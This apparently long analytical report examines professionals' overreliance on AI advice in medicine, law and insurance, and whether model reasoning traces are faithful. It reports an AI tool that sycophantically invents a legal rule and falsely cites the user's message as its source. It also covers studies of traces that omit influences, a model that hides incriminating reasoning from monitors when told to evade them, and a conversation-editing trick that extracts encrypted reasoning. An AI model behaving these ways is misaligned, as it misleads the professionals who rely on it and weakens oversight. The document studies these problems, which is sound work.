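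The physicians in Goh's study seem to have used the model too little, and those in Qazi's too much. This may be partly because Qazi's participants could open a finished recommendation, while Goh's had to question the model themselves. A finished recommendation is easier to adopt, whether or not it's right. The same doctor might also make both mistakes, rejecting good advice when they already have a strong first idea and accepting bad advice when they have no idea of their own.

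The evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. If the radiologists had accepted false alarms as readily as Dratsch's readers accepted wrong categories, they would probably have recalled more healthy women, unless the system raised very few false alarms.

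Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of overreliance in ordinary hospital work. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with the patient's history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed 2,069 of them. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone were 28.7% shorter than those with patients who had not used it.

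Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were copying PreA's assessments by comparing their notes on PreA's patients with their notes on the others. Copying should have made the two sets differ, but a classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the model's content.

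This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial had made copying difficult. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to stop them pasting it into their notes. A doctor can also adopt a diagnosis without copying the text. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful in their decisions, and 63 of those particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions.

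The trial also had no planted errors, and a specialist who accepted a wrong diagnosis once or twice a week would barely change the overall pattern of the notes. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left no note to compare. Where both diagnoses existed, they agreed more than nine times in ten. That could mean PreA was usually right, or that specialists tended to go along with it. The reliance ratios described earlier can't show which, because nobody recorded what the specialists thought before they read the report.

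### Two cases from the High Court

Court judgments show in more detail how a wrong output gets past people whose job is to catch it. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerned a homeless man's claim against the council. A pupil (trainee) barrister wrote the legal grounds and cited five cases that don't exist. One citation number was real but belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The grounds also misstated the Housing Act, which says a council "may" provide temporary accommodation, by describing this power as a duty.

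The law centre that instructed the barrister did not normally check the authorities barristers cited. The council's solicitor checked them and wrote to ask where the five cases were. The law centre replied, in words the barrister had drafted, that any citation errors were "cosmetic". Mr Justice Ritchie, who heard the council's application for costs, ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the High Court later decided against contempt proceedings in this case and in a second fictitious-citation case heard at the same time.

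It is uncertain whether this was overreliance on AI. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later accepted that she might have unknowingly drawn on AI-generated summaries in search results. Ritchie said that he could not determine whether she had used AI. Whether she did makes little difference to the lawyer's duty. The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's.

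The role of AI is much clearer in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), because the judge had 59 pages of transcripts. Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had applied for an order transferring a batch of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. The draft order would also have released the outgoing practitioner from liability. On 20 March 2026, the court asked what power it had to grant that release to liquidators.

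A junior solicitor put the question to an AI tool their firm was piloting. The first answers relied on rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files, so the junior asked about rule 12.37 instead. The tool replied, "You are right to raise Rule 12.37", and described an express power of release in paragraph 5. In fact, paragraph 5 deals with who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator, and the power described does not exist. When the junior asked for the exact words, the tool generated a convincing rule with two lettered sub-paragraphs and added a warning to check the text on the government's legislation website before relying on it.

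The junior emailed the invented rule to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself without success, and she assumed the junior had found it. Ten days after the court's question, the tool drafted a letter to the court. The supervising partner assumed the quotation was genuine and said the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it.

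Shortly after both had approved it, the junior asked the tool for the rule again and got the same text with a stronger warning. The junior then asked it to look up the official wording, but got nothing. When asked where the quotation came from, the tool falsely gave the junior's own message as the source. The letter went to the court with the invented rule in it. The judge looked up paragraph 5, found no such rule there, and searched the rules for the phrases in the letter without finding them.

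In its second letter, also written with AI, the firm claimed that the wording had only ever been a summary. The judge could not accept this explanation. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the High Court publicly admonished the firm, the senior associate and the partner. The firm referred itself to its regulator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents' botched AI use sparks dependency alarm*.

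The junior solicitor clearly overrelied on the tool. The two supervisors were relying on a colleague, as lawyers have always done. Neither knew that AI had produced the text, so they can't have been favouring a machine. The warnings that might have made them suspicious appeared in a chat window that only the junior could see.

### Why counts are not rates

By 2026, according to New Law Journal, barely a week went by without an English court admonishing a lawyer or an unrepresented litigant over AI. The *Ayinde* judgment has an appendix of similar incidents from several countries. Even a carefully maintained collection of cases can't show that lawyers increasingly overrely on AI.

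Nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate what share of them contain fabricated citations. Suppose, with invented figures, that courts find 50 documents with fabricated citations in a year when lawyers prepared 10,000 with AI, and 100 the next year, when lawyers prepared 100,000. The rate would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.1% even though the count doubled.

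The numerator is unreliable as well. It grows when judges and opponents start to look up every citation, even if lawyers behave as before. It can include people who aren't lawyers, and cases such as *Ayinde* in which no one proved that AI was involved. It also leaves out most of what could go wrong. An invented case is unusually easy to catch because anyone can search for it and find nothing. If a lawyer accepts a misreading of a real case, an opponent may not notice, because that requires reading the case.

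Medicine has no opponent who checks the doctor's sources, so its counts are likely to be even less complete. According to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These claims are a poor measure of how often doctors had followed bad advice by then, because most wrong decisions never lead to a claim, and those that do can take years to get there.

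What one would really like to know is the share of decisions that go wrong because a professional followed bad advice:

share of decisions spoiled = Pr(advice is wrong) × Pr(professional follows it | advice is wrong)

Experiments such as Dratsch's and Qazi's provide some evidence about the second factor in settings where the researchers have made the first factor very high, but incident counts don't measure either factor.

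### Why people accept bad advice

Professionals may follow wrong advice partly because it is worded fluently and confidently. People judge a colleague's memo partly by whether it is well organised and uses the right vocabulary, because someone who doesn't know the subject usually can't manage that. A language model can do both even when it is wrong. The invented insolvency rule, for example, contained the phrase "in an order made under this rule", as a genuine one might. But Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse, so this remains a reasonable suspicion. Confident wording also can't be the only cause, since the junior solicitor ignored several explicit statements of doubt.

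People may simply be inclined to take advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Since the advice was the same, the experiment can't show how its wording affected them, but it suggests that the label "AI" doesn't matter much. This is consistent with how the two supervisors acted, since they followed a junior colleague with no more checking than the junior had given the machine.

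Professionals also follow wrong advice because it agrees with their own view. Language models tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Cork*, the tool produced the invented power only after the junior had suggested the rule. The application already named that rule, so the answer seemed to confirm that the junior had been right. The junior's email to the senior associate called the court's question "a strange query". When the junior later described the quotation as more of a paraphrase, the tool's answer agreed, although the tool had generated the words as the exact text. A user in this position feels that the tool has independently reached the same conclusion, when it has mostly repeated the user's own view.

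Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from the university's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A claims tool that puts "reject" at the top of the file therefore gives the assessor a conclusion before they have seen the evidence, which makes their agreement a weaker check on the recommendation.

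Time pressure must play some part, but these studies don't show how much. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. Both groups had the same limit, so the trial can't separate the effect of haste from the effect of the errors. PreA's specialists saw their patients for about three minutes each. The law centre in *Ayinde* was an overstretched charity, and the barrister described an extremely busy practice. The firm in *Cork*, however, took ten days to answer the court's question. The junior was on holiday for some of that time but spent part of the rest asking the AI what the rule said, which took longer than looking it up would have.

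The difficulty of checking advice probably explains more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests that this could also explain why AI helps with mammograms but helped Goh's physicians so little. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but a physician checking a diagnosis argued over several paragraphs must do much of the reasoning needed to make a diagnosis unaided. No trial has tested this explanation directly. It would also explain why professionals may disregard good advice, since someone who can't easily tell whether the advice is right has little to go on except their first impression.

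*Cork* fits less well, because the check was free and took the judge very little time. People may weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Looking up a rule seems like a waste of two minutes to someone already convinced that it says what they hope. The professional who saves the time also rarely bears most of the loss. An assessor who skips the policy wording gets through the day's claims sooner, while a claimant goes without an income. Professional duties exist partly to correct this imbalance, and they work better when somebody is likely to notice a breach.

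When an organisation buys and installs a tool, checking its advice can seem unnecessary because the tool appears to have been tested, but sometimes no one has tested it independently. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any independent evaluation. When researchers evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez reports. Clinicians had not noticed this on the ward because they see alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't reveal how many cases the model misses overall.

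Layers of review can have the same effect. The partner in *Cork* trusted the people who had prepared the letter, and the senior associate trusted the partner, so each one's approval made the other's seem safer than it was. New Law Journal reported that the firm had recently invested in AI training, yet the senior associate told the court that she had been unaware of AI hallucinations. The High Court had already warned in *Ayinde* that in future cases it would ask whether the heads of firms and chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

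The law may give doctors conflicting incentives. Sánchez notes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. If doctors expect to have to explain disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it, agreeing is easier. An insurer creates the same incentive if it makes its assessors write a reason for every override but not for confirmations.

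### What happens to skill

Loss of skill through long use of a tool is usually called deskilling. Doctors and researchers have discussed it for years, but Sánchez found only one study that measured it directly, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before and the three months after it came into routine use.

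The outcome measured was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI assistance. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

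Six fewer patients in every hundred is a serious loss if the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that, because the researchers did not randomise anything and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Staff at a centre with an AI system might, for example, use it on the patients they are most worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find among the others. Seasonal variation is possible too. Medical Economics calls deskilling a pattern "already documented" among endoscopists, but one before-and-after study better supports Sánchez's description of the finding as an early signal.

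Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may not be the right word. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability. The endoscopists might have got used to a system that points out growths, and searched less actively without it. A lapse of attention could disappear after a few weeks of unassisted work, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could test this by taking the system away for a while and seeing whether the detection rate recovers.

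The benefit of the same kind of tool is much better established. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, reviewed by Sánchez, AI support raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the system running might reasonably accept some loss of unassisted skill in exchange. Accepting that loss would be unwise wherever doctors sometimes have to work without the system, or need their own skill to notice that it has failed.

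The Polish study covers experienced doctors, who had the skill before AI was introduced. Newcomers may face a different problem, because they can rely on a tool before they have learned the work. In *Cork*, the junior solicitor asked the AI what two sections of the Insolvency Act said, got an account that bore little resemblance to either, and apparently didn't open the Act. The judge found this concerning. The incident shows how someone might go for some time without practising reading statutes, though one case can't establish that junior lawyers are failing to learn how.

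### What better models change

Goh's and Qazi's trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which reduces the first factor in the formula above and can have a large effect. Dratsch's very experienced readers gave a wrong rating 17.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 54.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 36.8 percentage points. With wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, that gap adds about 11 wrong ratings per 100 mammograms. If the suggestions were wrong in only 2% of cases and the readers were just as easily misled, it would add fewer than one.

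The readers might become easier to mislead, since a system that is nearly always right gives people little reason to doubt it. Dratsch and colleagues used just ten correct suggestions to build trust in their fictitious product, and a good model would supply hundreds. But even if the readers got every mammogram wrong when the suggestion was wrong, an error rate of 2% would lead to fewer than two extra wrong ratings per 100. Improvements of this size are therefore worth having even if professionals stop catching errors altogether.

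More accurate tools make the professional's check much less productive. Suppose an insurance assessor needs five minutes to check a claim properly. If the tool is wrong on 20 claims in 100, the assessor finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking. If it is wrong on two, finding each error takes 250 minutes, or more than four hours. Most people's attention would drift, and a manager might well question whether the checking is worthwhile. The claimants affected by those two errors are no better off because errors are rare, and the errors may now be less likely to be noticed.

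The errors that remain may also be harder to see, though none of these studies measured that. The grounds in *Ayinde* cited five invented cases and also changed the Housing Act's "may" to "must", which turned a power into a duty. A tool that looks up every citation in a database of judgments would have caught the invented cases, and such errors should become less common as tools gain reliable access to legal sources. The same tool could still misstate the Act while citing the correct section. Someone who checked only that the section existed would miss the error, because noticing it requires reading the section with the question in mind.

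## Three ways reasoning can be hidden

A professional who suspects a subtle error will want to know how the tool reached its answer. In the disability claim, the assessor has only a paragraph about desk work, and the reasoning behind it could be hidden in three ways. The reasoning is withheld if the model wrote a reasoning trace but the assessor sees only a summary or none of it. It is misreported if the reasons given to the assessor omit something that affected the answer. It is unstated if the model never put the relevant computation into words.

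Suppose the tool wrongly writes in its trace that the policy pays only if the claimant can't do any job at all. An assessor who saw the trace would have a good chance of catching the mistake, so the remedy for withheld reasoning is to show it to someone who can use it.

Now suppose that the claimant's union membership changed the recommendation, but the trace, like the paragraph, discusses only desk work. Publishing this trace would not help, and it might do harm, because the assessor would then have two texts giving the same wrong reason. The insurer would have to test the tool by running the claim again with the union field blank. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the insurer would need to repeat the comparison many times, and on many claims, before a changed recommendation was much evidence that union membership mattered.

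In a third version, the model first answers "reject" without writing a trace and then writes the paragraph, so the vendor has no trace to publish. The vendor could make the model write out its steps next time, but that wouldn't recover how it reached the first answer, and the new steps might misreport the reasoning too. The assessor has to reassess the claim from the policy wording and the doctor's letter. The insurer could still find out whether the union field mattered by blanking it, but not how the model had used it.

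The reasoning behind one recommendation can be hidden in more than one way, even without an intention to deceive. If the trace mentions the union but the paragraph doesn't, the reasoning is both withheld and misreported. Publishing the trace would expose the misreport, but only because the trace contains the missing reason. If neither text mentions the union, its influence is unstated, and the paragraph still misreports the reasoning.

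### What the providers show

When OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, it withheld the raw traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a model-generated summary instead. The main reason OpenAI gave was that it hoped to monitor traces for warning signs, such as a model manipulating its user. For monitoring to work, the model had to be free to write anything in the trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

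The monitoring argument has some merit. A company whose customers read every trace would be tempted to train its models to write presentable ones, which are less useful for detecting misbehaviour. But the argument only supports letting OpenAI read the trace, and OpenAI doesn't know what kind of policy the claimant has. It also assumes, as OpenAI stated, that the trace is "faithful and legible".

Other developers showed more of their models' reasoning at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed users R1's full reasoning trace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

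Google made the same change to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and VentureBeat reported a backlash from developers who had used the raw traces to find faults in their applications. One called the change a "massive regression", and another described having to guess why the model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app. He accepted that some uses required raw traces and said Google could explore restoring them for developers.

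OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now document very similar limits on access to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written when GPT-5.5 was current, says that developers can't see the raw reasoning trace and get a summary only if they request one. Google also offers summaries that developers have to switch on. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the most explicit of the three, says that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that the newest models return no readable reasoning by default. Customers pay for the full trace whether or not they see any of it.

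If the assessor sees no reasoning, the vendor may never have switched the summaries on. The vendor could fix that in an afternoon, but if it rents its model from one of these three companies, it probably can't get the raw trace. To get it, the vendor could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can get the raw trace from the company's open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this.

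Fear of copying seems to have become a more prominent reason for withholding traces. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one, and traces are especially useful for this because they contain the working as well as the answer. Anthropic returns the full trace to customers only in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back in the next turn of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people had found a way to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it, by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic now blocks such edits on its newest models, either for new accounts or, in some cases, for all accounts. It argues that copied models can inherit dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. That may well be true, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how much each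 reason mattered.

When reasoning is encrypted, the customer keeps a record it cannot read. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. An insurer that had promised a regulator to keep the reasoning behind every rejection might not discover that its records were unreadable until the regulator asked for them.

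Auditors also complain that they can't compare the summary with the trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post published through the Social Science Research Council, points out that no tools existed to assess how faithful the summaries were. It proposes graduated access, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable records for regulators of high-risk systems. This seems sensible for an insurer, and it would partly address the worry about copying, since a provider could limit traces to a few vetted customers under contract.

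Some researchers doubt that the traces are worth much. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't understand them, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He and his co-authors also point to experiments in which models trained on false traces paired with correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on good traces. If a trace can be wrong without harming the answer, it may not record how the model reached that answer.

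### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful if the reasons in it reflect what actually produced the output. Close reading can't show whether a trace is faithful, because a sensible argument about desk work looks the same whether or not it affected the output. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves, so they know what the trace should mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used roughly the following procedure.

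1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now picks C and didn't before, count the answer as influenced by the hint. Set the other cases aside.
4. Check whether the trace of each influenced answer acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

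faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If a hint changes the answer on 40 out of 100 questions and is acknowledged in the trace on ten of those, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't affect the answer, so leaving it out doesn't make the trace inaccurate.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. Young reports that it tested six types of hint and that, when a hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's traces usually gave other reasons for the answer. The study also examined training that led models to exploit hints for reward, and found that the traces acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

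Both models are now old. Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions and found higher rates of acknowledgment. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. They also varied by type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
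|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Acknowledgments of hints were more common in the traces when the hints involved cheating than when they involved ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for an insurer, because a claim file won't contain a stolen answer key but may well contain an earlier rejection or a senior colleague's opinion, which are more like the hints in the top two rows.

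These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints may have been more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, or that his standard for an acknowledgement may have been looser. The figure for the professor hint also varied with the method of judging. It was 53.9% when another language model read the traces, and 97.3% when a keyword search came first and language models judged only the unclear cases. The second method presumably counted traces that mentioned the professor without saying that his opinion decided the answer.

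The same experiment partly supports the developers who want traces back. A cruder keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, found that reading only the answers would miss more than half of the influence, while 11.8% of cases had no mention of the hint in either the trace or the answer. On this evidence, publishing traces would reveal a good deal that final answers leave out, at least for models like these, though not all of it.

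### A larger study and a disputed headline

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reported a much worse result from 9,154 trials on eleven models. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

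The 20.7% is not comparable with the rates above, because it covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one of Mehta's examples, a model correctly explains what GDP stands for despite a tag that marks a wrong answer as verified. The model doesn't mention the tag, but there seems to be little reason for it to do so, since it didn't follow the tag.

Mehta's own counts allow a better estimate. In his main experiment, models picked the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 trials. All of these must come from the 3,819 trials in which he hadn't told the models to report hints, because models given that instruction always reported them. The rate of unacknowledged influence in those trials was therefore about 10%. Even that may be too high, because Mehta didn't first ask the models each question without the hint, so some of the 382 may be ordinary wrong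 answers.

The claim that models choose to stay silent is weaker still. Mehta asked about hints in the same conversation, where the model could find the hint by rereading the question. A yes therefore shows only that the model could find the hint when asked. It doesn't establish that the model had considered the hint earlier and left it out. As Mehta acknowledges, models may also have said yes because he had asked about hints. His outcome counts also record a denial when he asked in 317 of the 382 trials, which is hard to reconcile with 99.4% unless the models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

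It is also doubtful how far these results apply to traces, because Mehta searched the models' responses for certain words, and several of the models come from companies that withhold the trace. GPT-5.2's rate of 2%, for instance, probably describes its visible answers. The study is therefore more relevant to the claims tool's paragraph than to the trace behind it.

Mehta's findings suggest that vendors may not be able to fix the problem with an instruction such as "list everything that influenced you". When he told models to check for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of trials where there were none. An assessor using a tool with this instruction would have little idea which of the listed influences were real. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed misleading hints 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%. He didn't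 use the same questions in each condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Are hint tests too artificial?

Exam questions with a planted wrong answer are very different from a disability claim. The hints are unusual and always misleading, and a model may leave one out as too minor to mention. Still, other research that Young cites found frequent unfaithfulness without planted hints, and some hints, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C, resemble things that happen at work. In the insolvency case, for example, the junior solicitor suggested a rule to the tool, which then produced a power to match it.

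Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to concluding that a trace is unfaithful because it omits a hint. A language model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. A trace that omits the hint may just be incomplete, and the reasons it does give may be real.

They tested this on three fairly small models, using traces that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. In one test they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, it must have depended at least partly on the trace. This happened for more than 20% of the traces in many of their settings, and for 60% in one. They also sampled many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below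 50%. When the hint was a tag or a visual mark, more attempts barely raised the chance.

Finally, and most interestingly for the claim, they found that a trace can carry some of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For instance, the union field might lead the model to look for grounds to reject the claim, and so to take up the argument about desk work, which then does produce the rejection. The trace would accurately report the role of that argument but omit why the model went looking for it.

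Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, but they make a good objection to dismissing traces as fiction. Their objection is less reassuring for the assessor, who gets only one trace, not sixteen. If that trace leaves out the claimant's union membership, the omission is a serious problem even if the rest of the trace is not fiction.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Hint tests can show that something is missing from a trace, but they can't recover reasoning the model never wrote down. Anthropic notes that its models may skip the trace on a simple request, and a short claim file with a seemingly clear answer might count as one. In other cases the model writes a trace, but the decisive step happens in the computation between one word and the next.

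Changes in model design could make this more common. OpenAI reportedly used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, the model it began releasing in September 2026. In this design, the model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can do more of the work without writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning steps. Their concern was not necessarily that the design made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

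OpenAI accepts that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways of checking models that don't depend on the trace.

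All of this concerns catching misbehaviour, and a trace that is less useful for that purpose might still explain an insurance recommendation well. But it does weaken the case OpenAI made in 2024 for withholding traces. The company withheld them partly to keep them useful for monitoring, and by its own account they have become less useful, at least under adversarial conditions. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Traces might have become even less informative if customers had been reading them all along, but nobody outside the company can check this.

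### What a professional can infer from a trace or summary

If the assessor does get to see a trace, the most useful thing it can contain is a claim they can check. For example, if the trace includes the claim that the policy pays only when the claimant can't do any job, the assessor can open the policy and see that this is false. Whether or not the trace is faithful, the recommendation is then unsupported unless the file contains another ground for it.

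A remark about the union is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that union membership affected the result. Models often mention something and then disregard it. In Mehta's main experiment, the model mentioned the hint but still gave the correct answer in 1,331 trials, and mentioned the hint and followed it in 899.

If the trace doesn't mention the union, that is some evidence that the field made no difference, but how strong it is depends on the model. At an invented insurer, the tool lets union membership tip 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, and the trace mentions the union only in such cases. If the traces acknowledge the influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did for Chen's hints, the union will go unmentioned in 75 of the 100 affected claims and all 900 unaffected ones. An assessor who sees no mention of it should then put the chance that membership tipped the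 result at 75 in 975, or 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% they started with. At a rate of 70%, close to the average in Young's tests, the chance would be 30 in 930, or 3.2%. Mehta advises that an omission is almost no evidence either way, which seems about right for the first rate and too pessimistic for the second. The real rate for a claims tool is unknown, since both rates come from exam questions.

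The length of a trace is not a reliable sign of whether it is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, and Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the twelve models he studied. How much a detailed trace persuades people, whether or not it is faithful, depends as much on the reader as on the text.

An error that appears in a summary is just as checkable as one in a trace, but a summary is weaker evidence of what the reasoning left out, because an item missing from the summary may have been in the trace. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas. A passing remark about a union representative might not qualify as a key idea, even if it mattered a great deal to the claimant.

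The assessor would learn more about whether union membership played a part by having someone run the claim again without that field than by asking the tool. The tool's reply will be another piece of generated text, and there is no more reason to trust that it is faithful than there was with the first. When the junior solicitor in the insolvency case asked the tool where its quotation had come from, it gave a definite but false answer.

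## Does the professional need to see the reasoning

If a trace may be unfaithful, it isn't obvious how much the assessor loses by never seeing it. Still, many people feel that a professional shouldn't have to act on reasoning that a company keeps to itself. As an argument, the complaint goes roughly like this:

1. A professional must be able to justify the decision.
2. Justifying a decision based on a recommendation requires access to the grounds of that recommendation.
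3. The reasoning trace contains those grounds.
4. So withholding the trace prevents the professional from justifying the decision.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the grounds may also be available outside the trace. If the policy wording and the doctor's letter contain them, an assessor can justify the decision without seeing the trace. The argument needs the stronger premise that the professional can find the grounds only in the trace.

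"Grounds" is also ambiguous. It can mean the evidence for a recommendation (the facts and rules that make it right) or the mechanism (whatever happened in the model to produce it). In the disability claim, the evidence would be the policy's definition of incapacity and what the doctor wrote about the claimant's job. The mechanism might include the union field. The argument is appealing largely because premise 2 sounds true when "grounds" means evidence, and premise 3 sounds true when it means mechanism.

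### Justifying a decision without the mechanism

Premise 1 is hard to deny for anyone with a professional's duties, but it requires less than it may seem to. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance often can't describe how she recognised it, but she can point to the mass and say what makes it suspicious, and that is normally enough. An assessor who rejects a claim must likewise be able to cite a term of the policy and the facts that fail to meet it. The assessor's actual thinking matters mainly when someone suspects an improper motive. If the assessor rejected the claim out of dislike for unions, the decision would still be improper even if the assessor later found a respectable reason for it.

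Premise 2 can be read as demanding an account of the mechanism. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not make this demand. He suggested that people expect experts to explain their recommendations because they have something like structural engineering in mind, where an engineer knows which forces act on a bridge and can calculate whether it will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain of its mechanism. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified the prescriptions.

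Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because, according to the theory of the time, removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" and concluded that careful testing should come before explanation.

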